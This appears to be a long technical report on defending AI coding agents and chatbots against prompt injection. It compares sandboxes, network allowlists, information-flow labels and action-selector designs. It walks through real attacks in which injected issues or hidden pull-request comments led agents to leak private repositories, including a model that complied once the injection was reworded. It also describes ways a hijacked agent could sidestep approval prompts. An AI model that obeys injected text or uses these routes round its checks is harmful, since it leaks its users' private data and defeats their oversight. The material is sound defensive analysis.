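A malicious package can do its damage without deceiving the model, as soon as the agent installs it or runs the project's tests. An agent whose model resists every prompt injection would therefore still be exposed. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* lists malicious dependencies and compromised build scripts alongside prompt injection among the threats that a sandbox limits.

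### Why a short list of tools does not help

Replacing the shell with a few harmless-looking commands may not confine an agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this approach for their file assistant and give the example of `find`, a standard command that searches for files. `find` can also run a program on each file it finds, so an agent with only this command can run arbitrary code unless software checks its arguments carefully. The paper recommends a purpose-built search tool without that option.

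A purpose-built tool solves the problem for searching, but a coding agent also has to run code. Suppose it has only two tools, one to edit the project's files and one to run its tests. A hijacked model could write any program into a test file and run it, which gives it nearly as much power as a shell would. Without either tool, the agent couldn't check its own work.

Rules that approve commands by their text have a similar weakness. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets developers write such rules and evaluates them before a command starts. Anthropic notes that setting a variable in front of a command can change which program runs, so Claude Code does not automatically approve some commands that do this. An operating system can check each file and connection that the running program tries to open, and these checks still work when an approved command does more than its name suggests.

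### Asking the developer

In the first of the paper's three designs, the agent asks the developer to approve sensitive actions such as downloading a package or pushing a commit. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider these approvals burdensome, since people use a coding agent to automate the work.

A hijacked agent can also avoid asking the developer to approve anything that looks dangerous. Instead of downloading a malicious package itself, it can add code that imports the package. The build then fails because the package is missing, and the developer may install it to fix the error. Similarly, an agent that needs approval for web requests can write the request into the program and wait for the developer to run it.

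### Restricting the agent's sources

The second design is a sandbox that lets the agent use only trusted documentation and code when it performs sensitive actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this to make the agent much less useful, because programmers constantly consult unvetted sources. They add that the protection depends on how well the designer builds the sandbox and chooses its tools.

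Commercial coding agents use a looser sandbox, which lets the agent read outside text but limits the files and network addresses its commands can reach.

### Turning documentation into a strict description

The third design, described in the paper as the safest, applies the dual LLM pattern. A quarantined model reads the outside documentation or code and converts it into a description of an API, the set of functions a library offers to other programs. Software enforces a strict format, for example by limiting function names to 30 characters. The coding model receives only this description.

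Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add card payments to an online shop with a third-party library. The library's documentation page contains the following:

- The function `charge_card` takes an amount, a card identifier and an order number, and returns a receipt number.
- Amounts are in cents.
- After a timeout, the program should try again with the same order number, because a new one would charge the customer twice.
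- A paragraph planted by an attacker tells coding agents to install another package.

The quarantined model fills in a form. Ordinary code checks that each name contains only letters, digits and underscores, and that each type comes from a fixed list. The coding model receives this:

```
function: charge_card
inputs:   amount (integer), card_id (text), order_number (text)
output:   text
```

The form has no field for installing a package, so the attacker's instruction does not get through, but neither do the two warnings. Without them, the agent may write `charge_card(20, ...)` for a $20 order and charge the customer 20 cents, or create a new order number after a timeout and charge someone twice. The programmer can prevent these mistakes by reading the documentation and passing the warnings on, but that is part of the work the agent was supposed to do. The designer could add a field for the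 unit of money, with a choice of cents or dollars, but no fixed set of fields will cover every warning in every library.

An attacker can still put false values in the form. A field for units could contain "dollars", for example, and 30 characters are enough for a function name made of short words that read like an instruction. Extracting the function names from the library's source code with a parser, a program that reads code without running it, would be safer. An attacker who had altered only the documentation page could then not invent a name, although the library's own author still could. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an injection is unlikely to survive strict formatting, but they did not test this.

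The description also protects the agent only from what it reads before writing code. To test the payment feature, the agent has to run the library, whose code could search the computer for credentials. If the test fails, the error message may contain text from the library's author, and the agent needs that message to find the mistake. An agent with this design would therefore still need a sandbox, and would also have to pass error messages through the quarantined model.

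### Claude Code's sandbox

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) introduced a sandbox for Claude Code's shell commands. The company says the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. It works on macOS and Linux, and on Windows inside WSL2, a Linux environment. It is off until the developer turns it on with a command.

The operating system enforces the limits on each command and on any program that the command starts. Suppose the agent runs a project's tests, and a malicious package uses them to start a program of its own. With the sandbox on and its other settings unchanged, that program would get these results:

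| What the program tries to do | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the developer's SSH keys, used to log in to servers | Succeeds | Commands can read most of the computer |
| Send the keys to the attacker's server | Needs approval | The server is not on the allowlist |
| Add a line to the shell's startup file in the home directory | Fails | Commands can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the developer adds |
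| Change the project's Git hooks, scripts that run automatically during some Git operations | Fails | The sandbox protects them even inside the working directory |
| Change the project's source code | Succeeds | The agent needs to edit it |

Anthropic's launch post claimed that a compromised Claude Code could not steal SSH keys. With the current default settings, a command can read them, and only the network limits stop it from sending them out. The developer can block access to files and remove credentials from the command's environment, but has to name each one because Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect.

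A sandboxed command can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program that relays the agent's connections and runs on the same computer but outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each requested hostname against an allowlist that starts out empty, and Claude Code normally asks the developer about each new host. If the developer has turned off all permission prompts, the proxy allows any host the developer has not explicitly denied, unless a separate setting makes the allowlist strict. Most database drivers and ordinary `ssh` try to connect directly, so they fail even when their destination is on the allowlist.

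When a command needs a credential, Claude Code can give it a placeholder and have the proxy replace it with the real value in requests to approved hosts. A hijacked command could still misuse a GitHub token while it ran, but it could not copy the token for later. The proxy has to decrypt the command's traffic to make the replacement. On macOS, the replacement works only for credentials in environment variables, and commands cannot read a masked credential file at all.

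The web version of Claude Code, which runs on Anthropic's servers, keeps Git credentials outside the sandbox. The agent's Git program connects to a proxy with a limited credential. The proxy checks the request, including whether the agent is pushing to the branch set for that session, then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub. A hijacked agent could push bad code to that branch but could not take the token or overwrite another branch.

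### Why file and network limits need each other

If a sandbox limits only what a command can write and leaves the network open, a hijacked command can read the developer's SSH keys and send them to the attacker.

If the sandbox limited only the network, the command could not send the keys, but it could add a line to the startup file that the shell runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. The next terminal would run that line outside the sandbox, with network access, and the line would send the keys to the attacker.

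Claude Code lets developers turn off the file limits and keep the network limits, but Anthropic advises doing this only for work they trust not to expand its own access. A downloaded repository cannot turn off the file limits through its own settings files. Smaller exceptions can have the same effect as turning them off. For example, Docker, a program that runs software in containers, is controlled through a local channel called a socket. A developer might let a command use the socket just to start a test database, but that access effectively gives the command control of the whole computer.

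### How OpenAI's Codex differs

The sandbox in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows the same plan. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that programs that Codex starts, such as Git, package managers and test runners, inherit the sandbox's limits. The defaults are stricter than Claude Code's in several ways, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on by default? | No | Yes |
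| Network access for local commands | Through a proxy, with approval for each new host | Off, with approval for any command that needs it |
| If the developer turns the network on | The allowlist still applies | Access is unrestricted unless the developer also enables a proxy |
| Git's data in the project | Hooks and configuration are read-only | The whole `.git` directory is read-only |
| Windows | Inside WSL2 only | Directly or inside WSL2 |
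| Cloud version | An allowlist, with the GitHub token outside the sandbox | No network once the agent starts, unless the user enables it |

Codex's defaults are better for someone who will never open the settings. They also cause more interruptions, since the agent needs approval to install a package or to commit code, which involves writing to a read-only directory. Once a developer needs the network, Claude Code is easier to configure safely, because Codex requires two settings and the first alone lets commands connect anywhere.

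The cloud version of Codex first installs the project's dependencies in a setup phase that can use both the internet and the user's secrets. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work offline. An agent hijacked by a prompt injection therefore has neither the setup secrets nor a network connection. A malicious package could still steal the secrets if its installer runs during setup. Projects that need secrets only for a private package server could limit the damage by using a token that can only download packages.

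Codex can take in hostile text even when its shell is offline, because its web search works separately. By default, Codex gets search results from an index that OpenAI maintains and does not fetch live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to prompt injection but still advises treating the results as untrusted.

### Allowed websites that accept uploads

A network allowlist works only if none of the listed sites can pass data to an attacker. EchoLeak got data out through a Microsoft service that Copilot's page was allowed to contact, and a coding agent's allowlist can fail in a similar way. PromptArmor, a security company, cites the npm registry, which agents need to install JavaScript packages. Anyone with a free account can publish a package there, so an injection could make an agent publish one containing private data. Anthropic gives the same warning about broad domains such as github.com.

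Ready-made allowlists make this mistake easy. Codex's cloud version offers a preset called "Common dependencies", which covers sites developers often use to download packages. In 2025, Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* demonstrated that prompt injection could recruit a Codex agent into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, even when the agent was limited to that preset. The allowlist permitted the connection that the attack used. Leaving the network off during the agent phase, as Codex does by default, would have blocked it.

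If a task does need the network, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which programs normally use to fetch information. This should prevent the agent from publishing a package. A GET request can still carry data in its URL, but that helps an attacker only if they can see the requests the site receives. The setting also blocks legitimate uploads, such as sending test results to a reporting service.

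A company could instead run its own package server that holds approved packages and accepts no uploads from agents. The agent would need network access only to that server. Somebody has to approve new packages, which slows down projects that change their dependencies often.

Even a careful list of allowed hosts can be weak in Claude Code, because the proxy does not decrypt traffic by default and relies on the hostname that the command supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to disguise a connection to another host. For developers who need stronger protection, the company suggests a custom proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic. Such a proxy takes more work to run, and it can read everything the agent's commands send.

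OpenAI (2026) describes the network policy for its staff's use of Codex. The policy allows expected sites, requires approval for unfamiliar ones and blocks pastebin.com, where anyone can post text. The company also lets some routine commands run outside the sandbox without approval, including one that reads pull requests on GitHub. That command changes nothing, but it can bring an outsider's text into the model's input.

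### Tools that run outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run outside it and follow separate permission rules. If a developer blocks a credential file only in the sandbox's settings, the agent can still open it with its Read tool. A permission rule against reading the file is safer because Claude Code applies it to both the Read tool and sandboxed commands. The University of Vermont recommends that administrators set such a rule for anything Claude should never touch, because users cannot override it.

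MCP servers on the developer's computer also run outside the sandbox, with the developer's full access. So do hooks, which are scripts that Claude Code runs automatically. If an MCP server offers a tool that can run database commands, a hijacked model can use it regardless of the shell's restrictions.

To close this gap, a developer can put the whole agent inside the boundary. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares several ways to do this. The company's sandbox runtime applies the same kind of limits to the entire Claude Code process and needs little setup, though it is still in beta. A container takes more work, and a virtual machine takes the most but gives the strongest separation because it has its own operating system. Anthropic says the shell sandbox alone is not sufficient for an agent that works unattended.

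Commands can also run outside the sandbox. When one fails because of the sandbox's limits, Claude may ask to run it again outside. Some tools, including Docker, do not work in the sandbox, so developers may list them as exceptions. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a required program is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Developers can disable the retries and prevent Claude Code from starting without a sandbox. Claude can then run an incompatible command only if it is on the list of exceptions, and the developer has to run any others.

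### Two gaps that Anthropic has closed

Anthropic's documentation lists recent changes to behaviour that had left the sandbox weaker than a developer might expect, though it does not describe the earlier behaviour as a vulnerability.

The first concerned addresses on the developer's own machine. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy checked a hostname against the allowlist and then connected to whatever IP address the name pointed to. An approved name could therefore lead to a private service on the same computer, or to the address where cloud servers obtain their credentials. The proxy now looks up the name and, except for names such as `localhost`, refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses. Developers who use invented names for test websites have to add those addresses by hand. Codex's proxy makes a similar check, but OpenAI warns that an attacker who controls a name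 may be able to change where it points after the check.

The second concerned someone else's repository overriding the developer's settings. A repository can include a settings file for Claude Code, and before version 2.1.285, that file could turn unsandboxed retries back on after the developer had turned them off in their personal settings. The retries still went through Claude Code's permission checks. The developer's choice now takes precedence.

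A repository's settings file can still list commands to run outside the sandbox, and those commands then go through the ordinary permission rules. Claude Code ignores the list if an administrator, or the developer at startup, has disabled unsandboxed retries. Disabling them is sensible before working on a stranger's repository, because the settings file is untrusted data like the rest of the repository.

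### Code that the developer runs later

A coding agent must be able to edit the project, so a hijacked one can leave insecure code there. Anthropic says this limit applies to any sandbox that lets the agent write to the project directory. The code may do nothing harmful until the developer builds the project in an ordinary terminal, where the code runs outside the sandbox with access to the developer's files, credentials and network connection.

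Developers can reduce this risk by also running the project inside a container that holds no real credentials, at least until someone has reviewed the changes. They can't fully test a program that depends on a company database or payment service without access to it, but test accounts with invented data would allow much of the missing testing.

The container offers no protection once the agent's code is part of the product. OpenAI advises developers to treat the agent's changes like anyone else's, which means working on a separate branch, running tests and reviewing the diff before merging. Ordinary software can flag new dependencies, changed build scripts and new web addresses, where much of the danger described by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would appear. The author field of a change can be forged, so the reviewer should not read a change less carefully because of the name there.

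A missing security check is harder to find. If an injection makes the agent leave out the line that confirms a customer owns an order, the change adds no package and contacts no website. It looks like an ordinary programming mistake, and the tests will pass if the same agent wrote them. For code that handles logins, payments or private data, a person should decide before the agent starts what the tests must check, and the agent should not be able to edit those tests.

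## Coding agents that read public issues and pull requests

A sandbox on a developer's computer gives little protection when both the private data and the attacker are on GitHub. Anyone with an account can normally open an issue in a public repository. If the agent that reads the issue can also read its user's private repositories, a stranger can use the issue to try to make it copy private data to a public page.

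### The GitHub MCP demonstration

Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, the first author of the design patterns paper, demonstrated this attack in May 2025 in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited*. They connected Anthropic's Claude Desktop app to a GitHub account through GitHub's server for MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools. The server lets an agent read repositories, open issues and propose changes. It worked through the user's account, so the agent could read everything the user could.

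The account had a public repository containing a simple Pacman game, as well as several private repositories. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker posts an issue in the game's repository. It contains a prompt injection disguised as a suggestion to give the game's author more recognition.
2. The user asks the agent to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The agent reads the issue, follows the injection and reads the private repositories.
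4. The agent opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, in the public repository. The proposed text includes the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a short commentary, Willison recognized the three conditions for data theft: private data in the private repositories, untrusted content in the issue, and a way to send data out through the public pull request. One MCP server provided all three. A network allowlist would not have helped, because the agent has to reach GitHub to do its job and the stolen data went only there.

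In this attack, the agent made only calls that its user was entitled to make. It did not exploit a bug in the server, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also notes, so Invariant argues that GitHub cannot solve the problem with server patches alone. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

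Invariant proposes restoring the failed boundary between repositories by limiting an agent to one repository per session. Software compares the repository named in each tool call with those in earlier calls and blocks the call if they differ. In the demonstration, the agent would still have read the malicious issue, but the software would have blocked its attempt to open the first private repository. The rule would not have interfered with the user's request, which involved only one repository. A tool that searches every repository at once would need its own restriction, because a call to it might not name a repository.

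Invariant sells software that enforces such rules. A designer could get similar protection from an access token that covers at most one private repository, although Invariant considers token permissions too rigid for many agents.

### An issue-triage agent with labels

Information-flow control can block the same theft without confining the agent to one repository. Microsoft's announcement of FIDES uses the example of an agent that sorts incoming issues. The agent has four tools: `read_issue` fetches an issue, `post_comment` replies to it in public, `read_file` lets the agent quote source code, and `write_file` lets it fix obvious typos.

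An attacker opens an issue that looks like a report of a failed build on a Mac. Its last paragraph falsely claims a maintainer's authority and tells the agent to publish the file containing the project's secrets. Suppose the model believes this paragraph. The table tracks the labels on the model's context, which start as trusted and public.

| Tool call | Decision | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
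| `read_issue` | Allowed | Untrusted, public |
| `read_file`, on the secrets file | Allowed | Untrusted, private |
| `post_comment`, with the secrets | Blocked, because the tool accepts only public data | No change |
| `write_file`, on any file | Blocked, because the tool accepts no untrusted context | No change |

The agent can read the secrets but cannot publish them. However, these settings block much of the tools' intended use. `read_file` labels everything it returns as private, so the agent can't post a comment after reading any file, even to quote a line of code that is already public. It also can't fix a reported typo, because it has read the report. Finer labels would solve the first problem by letting `read_file` mark the published source code as public and only the secrets file as private. The typo problem is harder to solve, because a stranger's issue did cause the change.

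In Microsoft's example, the framework asks a person to approve both blocked calls. This makes sense for the typo, since a maintainer can see whether the correction is right. For the secrets file, it adds risk without benefit, because nobody should approve that comment. A developer can configure the framework to refuse instead.

The settings also appear to let an attacker dictate a public comment. After `read_issue`, the context is untrusted but still public, and the sample code restricts `post_comment` only by confidentiality. An injection could therefore make the agent recommend a malicious download as the official fix, under the project's name. Microsoft says in its introduction to the example that FIDES refuses `post_comment` while untrusted content is in scope, but the code contains no such rule for that tool. The code has no integrity rule for `read_file` either, and Microsoft's walkthrough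 allows that call in an untrusted context, so `post_comment` would presumably be allowed too. A developer who copies the example should test whether it blocks `post_comment` after the agent reads an untrusted issue.

The missing rule would be easy to add, but a maintainer would then have to approve every reply, because the agent can't answer an issue without reading it. Maintainers could instead write a set of replies in advance, such as a request for the version number or a link to the installation guide, and have a quarantined model read the issue and choose one. An attacker could then make the model choose the wrong reply but could not write a new one. However, the agent could no longer explain an unusual error in its own words.

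### How GitHub Agentic Workflows handles writing

GitHub Agentic Workflows, released in February 2026, lets a maintainer describe a task in ordinary language. GitHub's software converts the description into a job for GitHub Actions, which runs programs when something happens in a repository. An agent then does the job, often unsupervised, but it cannot write to GitHub directly.

All programs in an ordinary GitHub Actions job share one trusted environment, so a hijacked agent there could read credentials and contact any website. GitHub's *Under the hood*, published in March 2026, explains how Agentic Workflows splits up the job. GitHub assumes the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

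The agent runs in a container isolated from the rest of the machine, and GitHub keeps secrets out of the container. A firewall limits which websites the agent can reach. The agent calls its language model through a proxy, which holds the model provider's key. A separate gateway starts the MCP servers and holds their credentials, including the GitHub token.

An agent also needs compilers and other programs to work on code. Reinstalling them in the container would duplicate existing setup and require the firewall to allow more sites. GitHub instead gives the agent a read-only view of the machine's files and covers selected folders with empty ones.

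The agent can read from GitHub, but it can only propose changes. GitHub calls this system "safe outputs". If the agent wants to post a comment, it sends the text to a server that stores the proposal. Once the agent has finished, ordinary software checks the stored proposals in several ways:

- It rejects any kind of action that the workflow's author has not allowed.
- It limits the number of actions, for example to three pull requests per run.
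- It moderates the text and can remove unwanted content such as web addresses.
- It removes secrets.

A proposal takes effect only if it passes every check. Suppose a workflow may post one comment on each new issue, and a stranger's issue hijacks the agent. The table shows how this design should limit several attacks.

| What the hijacked agent tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Copy the GitHub token | Fails, because the token is in another container |
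| Send a file to the attacker's website | Fails, unless the firewall allows that website |
| Open a pull request | Fails, because the workflow allows only comments |
| Post 50 comments | At most one appears |
| Post a link to a malicious download | The comment appears without the link, if the workflow removes web addresses |
| Post a paragraph from a private repository | Succeeds, if the agent can read that repository |

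The last attack succeeds because a paragraph of ordinary text can pass every check. The software can recognize an access key by its format, but business plans and source code have no format that marks them as private. Stopping this attack would require software that tracks where the text came from, or an agent that cannot read private repositories.

In the March post, GitHub promised further controls "in the coming months" that would consider whether a repository is public or private and the role of an object's author. GitHub also records the agent's network connections, model requests and tool calls. Investigators can use these records to reconstruct a leak, but only after the comment is public.

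### GitLost

In July 2026, Noma Security published an attack that used this gap. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started whenever an issue was assigned to someone. The agent read the issue's title and body and replied with a public comment. It could also read other repositories in the organization, including private ones.

Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository, posing as a sales executive with requests after a customer meeting. An automated rule assigned the issue, which started the workflow. The agent fetched the README files (introductory pages) from one public and one private repository and posted both in a public comment. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the attack also targeted a third repository, which had no README to leak.

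An attacker would have needed only the ability to open an issue, because the workflow ran automatically. In Invariant's demonstration, by contrast, a user had to ask the agent to look at the issues and could have watched what it did next.

No company is known to have lost data this way. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) explains that Noma used its own repositories for the demonstration. A README is often among the less sensitive files in a repository, although nothing in Noma's account suggests that the agent's access was limited to that file. Attackers do use similar methods elsewhere. *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* mentions that in April the security company Forcepoint described ten prompt injections it had found on real websites.

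The model initially refused the standalone injected request, but complied after the researchers reworded it to seem like part of the existing task. As with the classifier in EchoLeak, whether this defence worked depended on the attacker's wording.

### Did the design or the configuration fail?

The leak was possible because the workflow gave the agent access to private repositories, let strangers supply its input and posted its output on a public page. Levi describes this as a mismatch between where the agent's permissions apply and where its inputs come from. Limiting the agent to the public repository would have stopped the attack, even with the model fully hijacked, because the agent would have had nothing private to post.

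Expert Insights similarly blames an over-permissioned workflow and a guardrail that the attacker's wording could bypass, more than a lack of defences. GitHub's guidance already recommended minimal permissions. The container, firewall and proxy also seem to have been irrelevant, since the attack stole no credentials and contacted no outside website. Even perfect safe-output checks would find little to remove in an ordinary README.

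However, GitHub's design is partly to blame for allowing such a configuration. Tool calls to GitHub pass through the MCP gateway, so software there could have recorded that the agent had opened a private repository and then blocked public comments for the rest of the run. GitHub itself wrote in March that it can control communication wherever it can observe it. A maintainer who wants an agent to understand the whole organization may not realize that the same setting exposes every private repository to anyone who can open an issue.

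Code can prevent the leak, as the one-repository rule and Microsoft's labels show. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that the flaw has no code fix, which may be true of the model itself.

There is little public evidence that GitHub changed anything in response. Noma told GitHub about the attack before publishing it and proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. According to The Next Web, GitHub had not added the note by the time the attack became public, and it did not respond to questions from The Register. Kiteworks, which sells data security products, says in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* that GitHub updated its documentation afterwards, but gives no source. It also says that Noma considers the underlying design flaw unfixed.

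Microsoft, which owns GitHub, says however that Agentic Workflows enforces information-flow control, much as GitHub's MCP server does by labeling data according to whether its repository is public or private. The post is undated but was written about a year after Invariant's demonstration, and it may describe the control that GitHub promised in March. It is unclear whether that control was available when Noma ran its test, or would apply to a workflow configured like Noma's. Until GitHub clarifies this, it is safer for maintainers to assume that a workflow can publish anything it can read.

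InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that Noma's recommendations include restricting the agent's permissions, limiting what it can post and never treating a stranger's text as an instruction. A maintainer can enforce only the first two through settings.

### A hidden comment in Azure DevOps

Later in July, Manifold Security disclosed a similar attack on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code and managing software projects. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes how a contributor to one project opened a pull request whose description contained a comment that the website does not display. Microsoft's MCP server passed the description, including the hidden comment, to the reviewer's agent. The agent then started an automated job in another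 project, read a confidential wiki page there and posted its contents on the pull request, where the contributor could read them.

Microsoft had already added spotlighting, its method of marking outside text for the model, to the tools that return wiki pages and build logs, but not to the tool that returns pull requests. Adding it there would make the attack harder but not impossible. Removing hidden comments before the model reads the description would have stopped this version of the attack and should rarely harm a review. A token limited to the project under review would have stopped the theft even if the injection had been in visible text.

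The attack has more prerequisites than GitLost. The attacker needs write access to a project, the reviewer must have access that the attacker lacks, and the agent must be able to call tools without asking for permission. Microsoft called the behaviour "a known class of AI risk" and advised customers to limit project access and review changes before asking an AI tool to act on them. A reviewer who reviewed the changes on the website would still not see the hidden text. As of 21 July, Microsoft had released no fix, and nobody had reported a real attack.

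This case also shows that labelling repositories only as public or private is too crude for a large company. If Azure DevOps data had labels like those in GitHub's MCP server, the contributor's description would count as trusted because it came from a private project, and copying the wiki page to the pull request would count as moving data between two private places. Software could detect the leak only if the labels listed who may read each item. It could then have blocked the comment, because the contributor could read comments on the pull request but was not allowed to read the wiki page.

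### One repository or the whole organization

Each of these leaks crossed a boundary between repositories or projects, so the simplest protection is to give each run access to only one repository or project. This restriction barely hinders an agent that sorts issues or reviews a small change, but other tasks need information from several repositories. The table compares Invariant's rule with the public and private labels that Microsoft describes, assuming each repository is labeled correctly.

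| Task | One repository per session | Public and private labels |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the same bug report in two public repositories | Blocked | Allowed |
| Copy a fix from one private repository to another | Blocked | Allowed |
| Answer a public issue using private code | Blocked when the agent opens the private repository | Blocked when the agent tries to reply |
| Post one team's private data where another team can read it | Blocked | Allowed |

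The labels allow more useful work but also leaks inside the company. Lists of readers would let the software distinguish a harmless copy from a leak, but someone would have to keep the lists up to date. Invariant's rule is much easier to set up and check, which is an advantage for a small team.

Some organization-wide work can be split into separate runs. If a company renames a function that 40 of its repositories use, an employee can start 40 runs with the same instructions, and each run can propose a change to its own repository. A malicious file in one repository can then affect only that repository's change. However, the company pays for 40 runs, and no agent can detect that two of the repositories have to change in a particular order. A person, or a plan written before any agent reads the code, has to set that order.

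It is harder to split up a task when a public report concerns private code. Suppose a customer opens an issue because a company's app fails at login, and the cause is in the private code on the company's server. A designer could use two runs:

1. The first run can read only the public repository. It reads the issue and fills in a form with the app's version, an error code and the affected component, chosen from a fixed list.
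2. The second run receives the form and can read the private repositories. It reports the likely cause in a private tracker.

An employee then writes the public reply. The attacker can put false values in the form, but the form has no room for an instruction. It also leaves out the customer's description of what happened just before the failure, which is often the most useful part of a bug report.

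The company could instead give the second run the full text of the issue. An injection could then take over an agent that can read all the private code, so safety would depend entirely on where that agent can write. If it has no internet access and can only post in a tracker restricted to authorized readers, the attacker can't collect the data. The agent could still mislead the developers with a false diagnosis or ask them to do something unsafe. Many companies could reasonably accept these risks for a better diagnosis, as long as nothing automatically copies the agent's report into the public issue and no other agent acts on it.

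Staged writes, as in GitHub's safe outputs, have a different drawback. The agent finishes before the software carries out any of its proposals, so it can't see the results. It can't open a pull request, wait for the project's automated tests and fix what fails. It can run some tests in its container, but not those that need a password or a private service. If the checks reject a proposal, the agent can't correct it, and somebody has to start another run.

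This hardly matters for issue triage, because few people mind if a reply arrives a few minutes later. For code repair, a second run could start from the test results, with the same restrictions as the first. Those results may contain text written by whoever contributed the code, so they are as untrusted as the original issue.

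## Rebuilding a customer-service bot

A customer-service bot's user may be the attacker, trying to get a refund that the shop does not owe or see someone else's order, whereas the developer who runs a coding agent wants it to work properly. However, most customers ask for the same few things, so a designer can list the bot's actions in advance, which nobody could do for an agent with a shell.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use a furniture retailer as their example. Its chatbot answers questions about opening hours, promotions, dimensions and assembly. It also handles tasks that customers could do themselves on the website, such as returning a purchase, cancelling an order or booking an installation. For general questions, software searches the company's documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. For specific questions, such as the price of a certain sofa, the bot calls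 a tool.

The main risk is what customers type. An employee could also plant an injection in the documents, though the company could presumably find out who did it. If there are too many documents to check by hand, the paper suggests scanning them with an injection detector.

### The one-dollar car

A customer-service bot represents the company, so it can do harm just by writing something foolish. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a "screenshot attack", in which a user gets the bot to write something off-topic, funny or insulting to the company, then publishes it.

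The best-known example dates from December 2023, when a chatbot on a Chevrolet dealer's website wrote that it would sell a car for one dollar. The user, Chris Bakke, had first instructed it to agree with anything he said, and he posted a screenshot on X. The episode embarrassed the dealer, but the chatbot could only write replies, so the dealer did not lose a car. A bot with a tool for issuing quotes or taking orders could have done more damage.

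The paper notes that regulations in healthcare and finance can restrict what a company's chatbot says about competitors, so an embarrassing reply may also break the law.

### Filtering by topic

The simplest of the paper's three designs adds a classifier that checks whether each message is about furniture, and the bot refuses to answer any that aren't. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect some false refusals but no severe loss of usefulness.

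The classifier makes one decision for the whole message, so an attacker can defeat it by combining a permitted request with a forbidden one. If somebody asks for a sofa's width and a rude poem about the shop, the classifier may approve the message because half of it is about furniture. The designer could split each message into requests and classify each one, but a model would probably have to do the splitting, and the attacker can try to mislead that model too.

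A topic classifier also lets through harmful requests that are on topic. It would not have helped the Chevrolet dealer, because a car dealer's bot is supposed to discuss buying cars. It would also let through a request to return another customer's sofa, because the request is about furniture.

### Choosing from approved requests

The second design is an action-selector, which compares each message with an allowlist of requests that an honest customer might make. If the message is similar enough to one of them, software carries out that request and sends the result to the customer.

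This design handles mixed messages better. The customer who wants a sofa's width and a rude poem gets the width, because the list contains no request for poems. At the car dealer, an offer of one dollar might have most closely matched a request for the car's price, and the bot would then have replied with the dealer's listed price.

The bot can't help with anything its developers didn't anticipate. A customer who asks whether a sofa will fit up a narrow staircase may get a refusal, or just the sofa's dimensions.

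### Setting the similarity threshold

To compare messages, software can use an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. If *m* is the vector for the customer's message and *r* is the vector for an approved request, their cosine similarity is

(*m* · *r*) / (‖*m*‖ ‖*r*‖)

This score equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The software finds the approved request with the highest score and carries it out if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Otherwise, the bot refuses or passes the conversation to an employee.

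A low threshold produces more false matches, in which the bot picks an approved request that the customer did not make, while a high threshold produces more false refusals. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues do not recommend a value, and the right one depends on the embedding model and on how the shop's customers write. A shop can choose a threshold by having employees label a sample of past messages with the correct request, or "none", and counting the errors at several thresholds.

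Suppose a shop tries this with 1,000 messages, 900 of which ask for something on the list. Each false refusal costs $4 of an employee's time. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Threshold | False refusals | False matches | Total cost if a false match costs $1 | Total cost if a false match costs $60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 27 | 58 | $166 | $3,588 |
| 0.80 | 90 | 21 | $381 | $1,620 |
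| 0.90 | 315 | 4 | $1,264 | $1,500 |

Each request should have its own threshold, because some false matches do more harm than others. The lowest threshold is best when a false match only shows a customer the opening hours, and the highest is best when it cancels an order.

Even for cancellations, a threshold of 0.90 is unattractive, because the bot turns away 35% of the customers it could have helped. The shop can lower the threshold if the bot shows a button labelled "Cancel order 2217" and waits for a click, because most false matches then waste only a few seconds.

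Similarity scores can also miss important differences. "Cancel my order" and "don't cancel my order" share a subject and most of their words, so their scores may be close. The employees should include pairs like this in the sample.

The threshold offers little protection against an attacker, who can reword a message until it matches a request on the list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because every request on the list should be safe to carry out, as in any action-selector.

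### One return, from message to reply

The paper's third design removes the customer's words before a model writes the reply. This form of context-minimization works well with an action-selector, as the example of a return shows.

Suppose Nadia has logged in to the retailer's website. She writes that her new sofa doesn't fit in her living room and she wants to return it. She adds that a manager promised to refund the $49 delivery charge too, and asks the bot to confirm the full $689. The sofa cost $640, and the shop does not normally refund delivery. The return goes through these steps:

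| Component | What it sees | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Login system | Nadia's session | Customer number 1041 |
| Request matcher | Nadia's message and the allowlist | "Start a return" |
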